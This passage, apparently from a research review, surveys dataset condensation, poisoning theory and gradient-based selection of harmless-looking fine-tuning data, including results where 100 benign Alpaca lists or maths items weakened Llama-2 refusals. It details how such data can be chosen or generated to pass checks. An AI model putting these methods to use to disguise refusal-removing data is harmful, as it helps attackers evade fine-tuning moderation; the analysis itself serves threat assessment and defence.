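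Nguyen and colleagues found that readable text worked much better than text made by replacing each embedding with the nearest token, ignoring fluency. The readable version reached 90.0% accuracy with a log perplexity of 5.2, compared with 80.8% and 13.3 for the nearest-token version. They did not report how well the optimised embeddings worked without any projection, so we can't tell how much performance is lost in total by making the data readable for a model of this size.

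Some of the output is also only loosely readable. The samples are recognisable as film reviews and tweets, but many stop in mid-sentence, and one contains the words "the over-dilting of the water made it a real downer experience". A perplexity limit would allow sentences that a careful human reader would find odd. The text's purpose was not hidden either, since a positive example was a sentence praising a film.

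### From labels to open-ended text

Fine-tuning a chatbot changes how it writes, and writing is a less constrained task than sorting reviews. *Transferable text data distillation by trajectory matching* (Yao, Hu et al., 2025) tests condensation on instruction data, the questions and answers that teach a model to follow requests. Rather than writing whole examples, the method keeps 5% of the real data and puts two extra embeddings in front of each example. It optimises these embeddings so that training on the condensed data matches the path that the weights of OPT-1.3B took when trained on the full dataset.

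The gains were small. On a set of school science questions, OPT-1.3B scored 51.1% without fine-tuning, 54.0% after training on all 270,679 examples, 52.4% on the selected 5%, and 52.7% on the same 5% with the optimised embeddings in front. To use the data with Llama-2-7B, Yao and colleagues replaced each extra embedding with its nearest word, which raised the model's score from 75.6% to 76.1%. Some of these words hinted at the answer, such as "disaster" in front of a negative product review. In one test, five extra embeddings worked better than two, but the method failed badly with ten, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of searching the larger space.

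Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, managed to change the general behaviour of larger models, in a protective direction. They wanted readable text that would make a model less toxic when fine-tuned on it. They first trained a copy of GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech. They then generated text, choosing tokens that the original model found more probable than the toxic copy did, and leaving out any that the original found implausible. The score of a text x is

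$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{toxic}}(x) \approx -\tau \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

where τ is the update that made the copy toxic. The approximation holds when τ is small, because log p_toxic(x) is then close to log p_base(x) plus τ times the gradient. One training step on x moves the weights along that same gradient. A high score therefore means that training on x pushes the model in the direction opposite to τ. This is a form of gradient matching that needs only the probabilities from two models, and it avoids the expensive step of differentiating a gradient.

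The text made with GPT-2 XL lowered toxicity in GPT-2 XL itself and in three models with about seven billion parameters each (OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B). So readable text can carry a broad behavioural change from one model to several larger ones. But lowering toxicity is a coarse change, because many different updates would do it and the text only had to produce one of them.

### Giving up on words

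In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a method called DASA, which leaves its data as embeddings instead of readable text. They used six models from the Llama and Qwen families with up to 32 billion parameters, the largest in this line of work. Ogawa and colleagues had found a maximum of 1.5 billion in earlier work.

DASA starts from a reference set of real text and looks at the activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes at each layer. For each reference example i, it calculates ζ_i, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in the activations. It then works out the direction v in which training on the synthetic data would push the weights, and how far that push would shift each example's activations, written u_v(z_i). Multiplying the two and averaging estimates the effect on the reference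 loss:

$$D(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \zeta_i \cdot u_v(z_i)$$

If ζ is (2, −1) for an example and training would shift that example's activations by (−0.1, 0.1), the dot product is −0.3, so the loss on the example should fall by about 0.3. DASA adjusts the synthetic embeddings to make D as negative as possible.

Zhang and colleagues made sets of 50, 100 and 200 sequences, each up to 2,048 tokens, from ordinary web pages. They tested the fine-tuned models on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and common sense. DASA usually did about as well as the real text it started from, and often a little better. Random embeddings with the same average and spread as the optimised ones made Qwen3-8B worse than no fine-tuning, so the optimised embeddings carried useful information.

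Fine-tuning services take prompts and replies as text, so they couldn't use this data, which consists of lists of numbers that go in at the model's first layer. Zhang and colleagues converted some embeddings to tokens for inspection and got broken words from several writing systems. They didn't train on those tokens, so their results don't show how much would have survived the conversion. They also ran GRADMM without its projection to text, so the version DASA outscored in most comparisons also used embeddings.

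The update to be reproduced was also small. Fine-tuning on 50 sequences of real text raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 45.79% to 45.91%. Other scores also moved by only tenths of a point with 50 or 100 sequences. With 200, they rose by about two points. Qwen3-32B went from 82.11% to 84.12% on MMLU with real text and to 85.26% with DASA. When Zhang and colleagues used training data written for each benchmark, the largest gain from real text was 4.4 points, for Qwen3-8B on a programming test, where DASA gave 3.2. Matching a change of this size is little evidence that DASA could reproduce a large one, such as the collapse in refusals to nearly 0% that Wallace and colleagues produced in gpt-oss. DASA also kept the real tokens as the targets the model had to predict, so its data was never fully separate from the original text.

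### Rewards from metagradients

GRADMM and DASA both measure the direction in which the data would push the model from its starting weights. A more exact approach is to train the model fully and measure how each example affected the result. Give example i a weight w_i that multiplies its loss during training, and let Φ be the trained model's score on a chosen measure. The metagradient is the derivative of Φ with respect to w_i, evaluated with every example weight set to 1. A positive value means that counting the example slightly more would have raised the score.

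The one-weight model from earlier predicts wx, starts at w = 1 and takes one step with a learning rate of 0.5. The goal is w = 3, so the score is Φ = −½(w − 3)². Example A has x = 1 and y = 2, and example B has x = 1 and y = 0. A pushes w up by 0.5 and B pushes it down by 0.5, so w stays at 1, where the slope of Φ is 2. The metagradient is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1 for A and −0.5 × 2 = −1 for B.

The calculation is harder over many steps, because an early example changes the model's weights for every later one. A direct calculation must trace each effect through the entire run, which normally requires storing every intermediate state. *GUILD* (2026), which uses metagradients to guide data collection for imitation learning, describes a recent solution called REPLAY that stores only a small number of checkpoints. This makes exact metagradients practical for modern models.

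*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dataset Policy Gradient, a method that uses metagradients to train a text generator. The generator, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, was prompted only to paraphrase Wikipedia articles. In each round, it wrote a batch of paraphrases, a target model trained on them, and each paraphrase's metagradient served as its reward. Reinforcement learning then made the generator more likely to write text like its high-reward paraphrases. The target model was reset to its original weights before the next round.

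It would be simpler to score the trained model and give the whole dataset that one score, but each full training run would then yield only one piece of feedback. Thrush and colleagues estimate that this could take thousands of times more compute than ordinary reinforcement learning. They prove that rewarding examples separately improves the generator in nearly the same direction, if training uses large batches and small steps and the loss is smooth and convex.

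### Drawing a pattern in the weights

To test how finely text could control an update, Thrush and colleagues chose targets unrelated to meaning. In one experiment, they tried to draw a QR code in the weights of the smallest GPT-2, which has roughly 125 million of them. They compared a 21-by-21 corner of the model's final weight matrix before and after training, counting increases as one colour and decreases as the other. After training on the generator's paraphrases, the 441 changes formed a QR code that a phone could scan.

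This took a lot of text. GPT-2 trained for 96 steps on 1,024 paraphrases per step, or 98,304 in all. Each paraphrase was at most 128 tokens long, so the dataset had up to 12.6 million tokens. Training the generator took 200 rounds, each with a new dataset of this size, for a total of nearly 20 million paraphrases. Thrush and colleagues ran the experiment only once because of its cost, and they did not test the generator separately on new articles.

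They studied a smaller pattern in more detail, a 6-by-7-pixel picture of the number 67. They tested each generator on articles it hadn't seen in training, again training GPT-2 for 96 steps. They varied how many training steps the metagradient covered while keeping the total number of paraphrases the same. Only a generator trained with metagradients over all 96 steps got all 42 pixels right, and it needed a second attempt with a different sample of articles. Generators trained with metagradients over one or eight steps got some pixels wrong.

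The method also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. It worked when the target model trained with Adam, the usual choice for language models, and failed with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even though Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates for SGD. With a single SGD step, the metagradient of example i is just

$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\, \nabla\Phi \cdot \nabla \ell_i$$

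where η is the learning rate and ℓ_i is the example's loss. This measures only how well one example's gradient lines up with the target. Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, and a metagradient taken through Adam includes the effect of this rescaling. Thrush and colleagues conclude that these extra terms are essential, but they don't isolate the reason.

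Adam probably contributes by amplifying weak gradients. If one weight has a gradient of 1 and another has a gradient of 0.001, a step of SGD moves the first a thousand times as far, while Adam's first step moves both by nearly the same amount. Most of the 441 weights in the corner would receive only weak gradients from any one paraphrase. But the picture depends only on whether each weight ends up higher or lower, so slight but consistent tendencies in the text could be enough to produce it.

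The paraphrases for the 67 pattern looked fairly natural. Thrush and colleagues print four outputs, all written in response to the same article about a German rally driver. The last, from the fully trained generator, opens with chatty remarks and then gives a coherent short biography. Earlier ones contain stray computer code mid-sentence and a claim that the driver was a firefighter, and in one the generator replies that it wasn't given an article. Small models make such mistakes anyway when they sample words at random, so the mistakes aren't clear signs of a hidden pattern. But four samples are little evidence, and nobody tested whether a human reader or a classifier could tell these paraphrases from ordinary ones.

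Other targets visibly affected the text. When the goal was to shrink the overall size of GPT-2's final weight matrix, the text degenerated into unrelated words from several languages. When the goal was to make Llama-3.2-1B better at predicting Spanish stories, the generator began writing stories in Spanish, although its prompt never mentioned the language. When the model had to learn to predict a particular 32-character identifier, the generator wrote out the identifier. The training setup did not reward fluency or penalize departures from normal paraphrases, so the text stayed natural only when the target happened to be compatible with natural text.

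In the Spanish experiment, a generator trained with SGD metagradients never learned to write in Spanish, but 10 million tokens of its output still lowered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's perplexity on the Spanish stories from 204 to 54. Text from the untrained generator raised it to 218, and Spanish text from the generator trained with Adam lowered it to 31. This bears on disguise because it shows that text can improve a model at something without being an example of it, though the generator's paraphrases may have helped by picking up the style of the stories.

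### Precision, volume and model size

The QR code is the most precise effect anyone has produced with readable text, and it used about 223 paraphrases per square. The smaller pattern used about 2,300 per pixel. Thrush and colleagues didn't look for the smallest dataset that would work, so fewer paraphrases might be enough. But the QR code only determines whether 441 of the roughly 38.6 million numbers in one matrix go up or down. The rest were free to change in any way, so this is far from reproducing a chosen update in full. The model was also very small by current standards, and the researchers needed its weights to compute the rewards.

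GRADMM needed only 5 to 100 sentences, on models ten times larger, but its task was much easier because the model only had to learn to report a judgement it could already make, and a rough gradient was enough for that. *UniDetox* changed the behaviour of models with seven billion parameters. Neither method had to reproduce a particular set of weights. Training on a few precisely chosen examples has come close to matching the results of the full dataset mainly when the examples could remain embeddings rather than readable text.

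A harmful update that removes refusals is probably closer to GRADMM's task than to the QR code, since the model can already comply with harmful requests and many different updates would make it do so. The update may therefore not need to be precise at the level of single weights. But the GRADMM sentences were openly about the task they taught, and the only check on them was a perplexity limit. None of these experiments required a small set of sentences to produce one behaviour while appearing to be about something else.

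## Is there a smallest dataset that can reach a given model?

An experiment can put an upper limit on N by finding a small dataset that works, but it can't show that a smaller one would fail. For simple models, mathematical proofs can give lower limits. They can also show that an attacker can't reach some targets under a given check, however much data the attacker adds.

### Cancelling the clean gradient

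Training comes to rest where the average gradient over the training data is zero. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, used this to work out which models an attacker can produce by adding examples to a clean dataset. At the attacker's target weights w, the clean data usually have a non-zero gradient, so clean training would move the model away. The target is reachable if planted data can cancel that gradient:

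$$g_{\text{clean}}(w) + r \, g_{\text{planted}}(w) = 0$$

Here each g is an average gradient at the target and r is the poisoning ratio.

The one-weight model from earlier predicts wx and has the loss ½(wx − y)². Suppose every clean example has x = 1 and y = 3, and the attacker wants w = 5. Each clean example then has a gradient of 2 at w = 5. With one planted example per clean one, each planted example needs a gradient of −2 to cancel this, which x = 1, y = 7 gives. With one planted example per 100 clean ones, it needs a gradient of −200, which takes y = 205 at the same x. The fewer planted examples there are, the more extreme each has to be. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they attacked a linear regression on synthetic data. They reached the target at every ratio of planted to clean data they tried, but the planted points lay farther from the clean ones at lower ratios.

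A check on the data limits how extreme the examples can be. The theory represents this limit with an admissible set, Γ, which contains every planted dataset the attacker is allowed to use and so formally defines "innocuous-looking". If a check C inspects examples one at a time, Γ consists of all mixtures of examples that pass C.

Suppose the check in the one-weight model requires x = 1 and rejects any y above 10. The strongest example that passes has a gradient of 5 − 10 = −5, so the attacker needs a ratio of at least 2/5, or 40 planted examples per 100 clean ones. If the check rejects any y above 4, every example that passes pushes w below 5, so no number of them can hold w at 5. Making the check stricter can therefore raise N gradually and then make the target unreachable.

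The same reasoning applies to a model with many weights. A target is unreachable at any ratio if, along some direction, every admissible example, including the clean ones, pushes the weights away from the target. Finding such a direction for a moderation classifier and a model with billions of weights would be far harder than it is here.

### A threshold for classifiers

Without a check, least-squares regression has no minimum ratio, because an attacker can make an example's gradient as large as they like by making its error large enough. Logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an input belongs to one of two classes, does have a minimum ratio.

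Let x̃ be the input multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, and let t = w · x̃. A positive t means that the model classifies the example correctly, and a larger t means that it is more confident. The gradient is −x̃/(1 + eᵗ), so its inner product with the target weights is

$$\langle w, g \rangle = -\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}$$

An attacker can make an example more extreme by increasing t, but the model is then already confident about it, and the gradient soon shrinks. The fraction t/(1 + eᵗ) peaks at about 0.278, when t is about 1.28. At t = 10 it is only 0.0005. One planted example can therefore offset at most 0.278, which gives the threshold

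$$r \ge \frac{\langle w, g_{\text{clean}}(w)\rangle}{0.278}$$

If the inner product of the target weights with the clean gradient is 0.05, the ratio must be at least 0.05/0.278 ≈ 0.18, or about 18 planted examples per 100 clean ones. Below that ratio, no planted data can produce the target, even with no check.

The threshold applies only when the inner product is positive. In that case the clean data would shrink the weights and make the model less confident, so the planted examples have to make it more confident, and they can do so only up to a limit. When the inner product is negative, the planted examples have to keep its confidence down. Badly misclassified examples can do that without limit, so any ratio above zero is enough.

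The required ratio therefore depends on the model's confidence as well as its decisions. Lu and colleagues give an example with three training points in which doubling the weights learned from clean data leaves every classification unchanged. An attacker needs about two planted examples for every three clean ones to reach the doubled weights, but none to get the same classifications.

### Tests on neural networks

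For neural networks, reaching a similar threshold is necessary but may not be enough. To test this, Lu and colleagues first damaged trained image classifiers by overwriting their weights, and used the damaged weights as targets. Their method, Gradient Canceling, starts from random clean images and adjusts the pixels, but not the labels, until the gradient from the planted data cancels the gradient from the clean data as nearly as possible. They then retrained each model on the clean and planted data together.

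| Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Target weights | Threshold ratio | Ratio 0.03 | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 1 | At threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.9 | 1.15 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 69.7 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.8 | 0.98 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 1.29 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| ResNet-34, Tiny ImageNet | 24.8 | 1.08 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 22.8 |

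Retraining at the threshold did nearly as much damage as overwriting the weights, but it took roughly as many planted images as clean ones. Far fewer planted images still did much of the damage. ResNet-18 lost 13.7 points at a ratio of 0.03, about one forty-third of its threshold. The threshold limits how closely an attacker can reproduce particular weights, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a smaller dataset can do.

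The thresholds in the table also come from the two-class formula, which predicted the results better than the formula proved for more classes. The proved thresholds are about four times lower for ten classes and eleven times lower for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the multi-class formula divides by about 7.8, compared with 0.278 in the two-class formula, so its guarantee would be 28 times weaker for the same inner product.

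One experiment shows the effect of a tighter admissible set. Without a limit, Gradient Canceling can produce pixel values outside the range of real images. Clipping them to the range of the clean data roughly halved the damage. For logistic regression on MNIST, the accuracy loss at a ratio of 0.1 fell from 63.8 points to 26.8. Adding more clipped images barely increased the loss, which was 29.0 points at a ratio of 1. But the clipped images were harder to filter out. At a ratio of 0.03, Sever, a defence that removes examples with unusual gradients, recovered 10.0 points of the accuracy lost to the unclipped attack but only 1.6 points of that lost to the clipped one.

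The number of *distinct* planted examples can be much smaller than the ratio suggests. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang that two distinct points, repeated as many times as needed, are often enough for a two-class linear model. The repeats still count towards the ratio, so the threshold still applies, but removing duplicates could matter as a defence. Neural networks need at least as many distinct planted points as the rank of the clean gradient for the last layer (the number of independent directions in that gradient), which calls for more variety. In a language model each predicted token would count as a point, so one long reply could supply many of them.

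### Some targets are easier than others

Attackers need far less data when they want to change only one prediction. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that make a classifier mislabel one chosen test image. The admissible set was strict, since the attacker could change training images only by amounts too small for a person to notice and had to keep the images' correct labels. The attacker knew the clean data, the architecture and the training method.

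They ran 900 such attacks on images of planes in CIFAR-10, altering 1% of the training set, or 500 images. The average success rate was 79%, but it varied a lot between attacks. About 59% of the attacks worked in all eight training runs, while 17% worked in fewer than 40% of runs.

Xu and colleagues found that a defender could partly predict how hard a test image would be to attack without running an attack. They trained 100 clean models for 40 epochs each and counted how often the models classified each test image correctly during training. Among planes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the images classified correctly most often and 94% of the time on those classified correctly least often. In a separate test on ten hard images, raising the altered share of the training data from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%.

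They also measured how large a single gradient step must be to change the prediction, and used the weights after that step as the target in the formula from Lu and colleagues. For planes, the average threshold was 0.24% for the hardest wrong class to induce and 0.19% for the easiest. For dogs the order was reversed, with 0.10% for the hardest and 0.25% for the easiest, so the formula gives only a rough ranking. The score from clean training also failed on Tiny ImageNet, where one set of attacks succeeded in 66% of trials for high-scoring images and 25% for low-scoring ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that those models had too little data per class to give stable predictions.

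### When the customer supplies all the data

A poisoning ratio applies only when the training set includes someone else's clean data. At a fine-tuning service, the customer may supply every example. In that case the customer has no clean gradient to cancel and only needs data whose average gradient is zero at the target. A provider could restore a threshold by mixing its own safety examples into every job. Lu and colleagues similarly propose designing clean data to limit future poisoning.

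Research on machine teaching covers the case where one party chooses all the data. The teaching dimension of a model is the size of the smallest training set from which a given learning algorithm produces exactly that model. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, calculated it for several linear methods with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression, which is least squares with such a penalty, needs one example. Logistic regression needs

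$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\lambda \|\theta^*\|^2}{0.278} \right\rceil$$

where θ* is the target weights, λ is the strength of the penalty, and the brackets mean rounding up. The constant 0.278 returns because the examples now have to cancel the pull of the penalty instead of the pull of clean data. If λ‖θ*‖² is 1, four examples are enough, and doubling the weights raises this to 15. If only the classifications matter, one example is enough. The examples that Liu and Zhu construct for logistic regression are identical copies, and they warn that teaching sets can look unusual.

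Fine-tuning also normally stops long before the gradient reaches zero, so training can end at a target that isn't a resting point. The earlier example with x = 1 and y = 5 moved the model's one weight from 1 to 3 in a single step, although training to the end would take it to 5. A target is much easier to reach when the starting weights are known. In linear regression with D weights, one example can then reach any target in one step, because x can point along the required change and y can set its length. Wang and colleagues analysed the case where the starting weights are unknown. One step then has to erase their effect in all D directions. Each example moves the weights along only one direction, so the dataset needs at least D examples.

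### Theorems on the size of condensed datasets

*Provable and Efficient Dataset Distillation for Kernel Ridge Regression* (Chen, Huang and Weng, 2024) proves that one synthetic example per class is, in general, necessary and sufficient to recover the exact weights of a linear ridge regression. For CIFAR-10, that means ten examples, whatever the size of the original dataset. If the images are fixed in advance and only the labels can change, the minimum rises to the number of values in an image, which is 3,072. Restricting the examples in this way raises N by a factor of about 300.

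The same theorem shows how extra examples can make the dataset look more innocuous. With one example per class and no penalty, the labels and target weights fully determine the images. With more examples there are infinitely many solutions, and Chen and colleagues give a formula for finding one close to a chosen set of real images. They illustrate it with 500 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-100.

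Izzo and Zou (2023), in *A Theoretical Study of Dataset Distillation*, showed that a single point can exactly recover a trained generalized linear model, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. For linear regression, they also built a small set that gives the same result as the original data when any additional data is added to both. They proved that no similar construction is possible for logistic regression. A condensed upload might therefore stop working as intended if the provider adds its own examples.

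*Algorithmic Guarantees for Distilling Supervised and Offline RL Datasets* (2025) explains why a small dataset can replace a large one in linear regression. The loss depends on the data only through averages of products of pairs of values, and d + 1 points can reproduce all of those averages for inputs with d values. The small set then has the same loss as the large one at every setting of the weights, so training on either set follows the same path from any given starting weights, provided each step uses the whole set.

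Less restricted models can need many more points. Kernel ridge regression fits a linear model to transformed inputs, which lets it learn curved relationships. *On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets* (2023) proved that the number of points sufficient for a good approximation grows slightly faster than the model's effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how many independent patterns it can fit. Izzo and Zou showed that exact recovery with the Gaussian kernel, a common choice, may require a condensed set as large as the original. Chen and colleagues proved that one example per class is generally not enough for the fixed features of a deep nonlinear network.

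*Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations…* (Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi, 2026) contains the result closest to ordinary neural network training. It covers two-layer networks trained by a finite number of gradient steps from a known start, on a task that depends on the input values only through k combinations of them. In the first phase of training, the network learns which combinations matter, and about k² synthetic points are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. When k is 1, a single point can be enough. A second synthetic set then fits the final layer, and the storage it needs grows with the width of the network.

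On this account, the size of the condensed set depends more on the complexity of the task than on the size of the original dataset. Kinoshita and colleagues cite image results that fit this. Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 are about 13, 19 and 26. Accuracy after gradient matching with 500 images falls in the same order, and is about 82% for SVHN. Three datasets are weak evidence, since they differ in other ways too. If weakening refusals is a simple change in this sense, it might need very few examples. But the proof lets the synthetic inputs take any values. It also requires many real examples to build them, and that number grows at least as fast as d⁴.

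### A toy count for ordinary examples

These theorems mostly assume that an attacker can build each example from scratch. Someone who has to choose among existing, ordinary texts has much less control, because each text also moves the model in many directions unrelated to the target. A simple mathematical model can illustrate the numbers involved, though they are not measurements.

Suppose each example moves the weights a distance c along the target direction and a distance 1 in a random direction at right angles to it, independently of the other examples. After n examples, the useful parts add up to nc. The random parts partly cancel, so their total length is only about √n. The cosine similarity between the whole update and the target is then

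$$\cos = \frac{nc}{\sqrt{n^2c^2 + n}} \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\cos^2}{1-\cos^2}\cdot\frac{1}{c^2}$$

For a cosine similarity of 0.9, the first fraction is 0.81/0.19 ≈ 4.26, so n is about 4.26/c².

| Useful movement per example, c | Examples for cosine 0.5 | Cosine 0.9 | Cosine 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 133 | 1,705 | 19,701 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 426 | 4,925 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 107 | 1,231 |

The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of c, so quadrupling c cuts the number by a factor of 16. Careful selection could therefore matter a lot, even if each selected text still points almost entirely in irrelevant directions. At c = 0.2, a single example has a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with the target. Raising the overall cosine similarity from 0.9 to 0.99 takes more than eleven times as many examples, so an attacker who needs only a rough match can use far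 fewer.

Repeating the same examples doesn't help in this model. It makes the update longer, but the useful and random parts grow in proportion, so the direction stays the same. The n in the formula therefore counts distinct examples, not training steps.

The assumption of independent noise is probably the least realistic. Texts on the same subject or in the same format push the model in some of the same irrelevant directions, and this shared part doesn't average out. If it has size s in each example, the cosine similarity can't exceed c/√(c² + s²). With c and s both 0.05, the limit is 0.71, so adding examples can't raise it to 0.9. An attacker could also benefit from correlation by choosing examples whose irrelevant parts cancel. Together, two examples with exactly opposite noise would match the target direction perfectly.

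The formula also treats c as fixed, but the loss surface of a neural network is curved, so an example's gradient changes as the weights move. An example that helps at the start may later do nothing or push the weights the other way. This error is small if the weights move only a little in total. With large steps, the model can overshoot, and the effects of the examples no longer simply add up. The count is most plausible for a short round of fine-tuning with small steps on varied data, and even then it predicts the direction of the update, not how often the model will answer a harmful request.

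## Can examples already in ordinary datasets do the work?

Condensation methods produce new training examples. An attacker wouldn't need new ones if they could find harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals in public datasets. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched two widely used collections of everyday requests and answers, Alpaca (about 52,000 examples written by a language model) and Dolly (about 15,000 written by people). Fine-tuning on 100 examples selected from Alpaca weakened a model's refusals about as much as fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful ones.

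### Scoring examples by their gradients

Suppose one training step on a candidate example z, with learning rate η, moves the weights from θ to θ′. If the step is small, the loss on some other example z′ falls by approximately

$$\ell(z'; \theta) - \ell(z'; \theta') \approx \eta\, \nabla\ell(z; \theta) \cdot \nabla\ell(z'; \theta)$$

If z′ is a harmful request with a compliant answer, a positive dot product means that training on z makes the harmful answer more probable. In a model with two weights and a learning rate of 0.01, the harmful example might have gradient (3, 4). A candidate with gradient (2, 1) gives a dot product of 10, so training on it lowers the harmful example's loss by about 0.1. A candidate with gradient (2, −2) gives −2, which raises the loss by about 0.02. The candidate's subject doesn't enter the calculation, so a cooking question could score higher than a question about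 crime.

He and colleagues compared each candidate with the average gradient of a reference set of ten harmful examples. They scaled all gradients to the same length, because the method otherwise favoured short texts. They also used only the first few tokens of each reply, where a model usually either refuses or begins to answer.

They then added a second reference set with the same ten requests and safe replies, most of them refusals. The final score is

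$$s(z) = g(z) \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z) \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

where g(z) is the candidate's gradient and the other two are the averages for the reference sets. A compliant answer and a refusal to the same request have a lot in common, such as the subject, and the subtraction removes what they share. Suppose the first of two weights affects how the model handles the subject and the second affects whether it complies. The harmful reference might be (3, 1) and the safe one (3, −1). Against the harmful reference alone, a candidate with the gradient (2, 0) scores 6 and one with the gradient (0, 1) scores only 1. After the subtraction the first scores 0 and the second scores 2, and the second is the one that moves the model towards compliance.

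He et al. also tried representation matching, which requires less computation. It compares the model's internal activations at the last token of each reply and picks the candidates closest to the harmful examples. The method assumes that examples with similar activations also have similar effects in training, but no derivation supports this assumption.

### Damage from 100 examples

Before selecting examples, He and colleagues used keywords to remove openly harmful entries and refusals from both datasets. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on each selection and gave each resulting model 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

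| Fine-tuning data (attack success rate, %) | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 (8.6) | 8.2 (5.0) |
| 100 selected by gradient | 66.5 (5.5) | 53.3 (17.4) |
| 100 selected by representation | 71.0 (2.0) | 31.8 (6.0) |
| The whole dataset | 34.6 (9.2) | 44.8 (8.2) |

The rate was 0% before fine-tuning and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. The selected Alpaca examples were therefore as damaging as the harmful ones, and more damaging than the whole of Alpaca. The comparison with the whole dataset isn't exact, because that run made a single pass in larger batches. The Dolly result varied much more between runs, with an average of 53.3% and a standard deviation of 17.4 points.

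The higher score for harmless lists, 71.0% against 65.8% for harmful data, doesn't show that the lists are worse. He et al. also counted every answer that contained no refusal phrase, and by that measure the two were nearly equal, at 94.6% and 95.3%. The sample answers they print are mostly short, generic lists of steps, and GPT-3.5 may have rated a numbered list higher than an equally vague paragraph.

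The result shows that, for this model, N is at most 100 at an attack success rate of about two thirds. The check C was only a keyword filter, but the examples selected from Alpaca would probably pass a human reader's check too, since they are things like tips for staying motivated and simple sums.

### Where the explanation falls short

If the first-order argument were complete, scores based on the harmful reference set alone would predict damage, with the highest-scoring examples doing the most and the lowest-scoring examples the least. He et al. tested both ends of the ranking.

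| Attack success rate (%) | Alpaca, highest 100 | Alpaca, lowest 100 | Dolly, highest 100 | Dolly, lowest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful references only | 46.6 | 53.1 | 4.9 | 47.9 |
| Harmful and safe references | 66.5 | 3.8 | 53.3 | 17.5 |

With harmful references only, the highest- and lowest-ranked Alpaca examples were about equally damaging, and the lowest-ranked Dolly examples did more damage than the highest-ranked. Adding the safe references largely fixed this, but the lowest-ranked Dolly examples still did more damage than random ones (17.5% compared with 8.2%). He and colleagues suspect that the simpler score misses some confounding factor. The choice of references mattered too. When the harmful requests involved hate speech instead of illegal activities, the top 100 Alpaca examples gave 40.2%.

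Another problem is that the measured similarities only partly match the damage. List-style examples had a cosine similarity of 0.05 with the harmful data, school maths problems had 0.01, and random samples averaged about −0.04. The signs fit the theory, since lists and maths were more damaging than random data. But if the theory is right, random examples should have made harmful answers *less* likely because their similarity was negative, and they raised the attack success rate from 0% to 13%. A hundred random maths problems also did about as much damage as a hundred random lists, with attack success rates of 41.0% and 39.4%, despite their lower similarity.

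A cosine similarity of 0.05 is higher than chance for a model of this size, but it still means that lists and harmful examples initially push the weights in almost unrelated directions. The selected data therefore seem to reproduce the behaviour that follows a harmful update without reproducing much of the update itself. The similarities describe only the start of training, and the two runs may have become more similar later.

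Emergent misalignment provides better evidence that gradients can connect very different texts. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) took two models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A randomly chosen insecure example was more similar to the harmful answers than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, where chance would give 50%. But they measured this in models that were already misaligned, so the results don't show that anyone could have predicted the misalignment from the original weights.

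### Which harmless formats weaken refusals?

Many of the selected examples were lists. All of the top Alpaca examples by representation were lists, as were about half of the top Dolly examples by gradient. Of the 100 Alpaca examples selected by gradient, 45 were requests for a list. With the hate-speech references, 32 of the 100 selected examples were maths or unit conversions.

A ranking can favour a format even if the format doesn't cause the harm, so He and colleagues tested lists and maths directly. They ignored the scores and drew 100 random lists and 100 random maths examples from Alpaca. The lists gave an attack success rate of 39.4% and the maths examples 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for random data of all kinds. They also rewrote the answers in a random sample as lists, which raised attack success from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because only the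 format of the answers changed.

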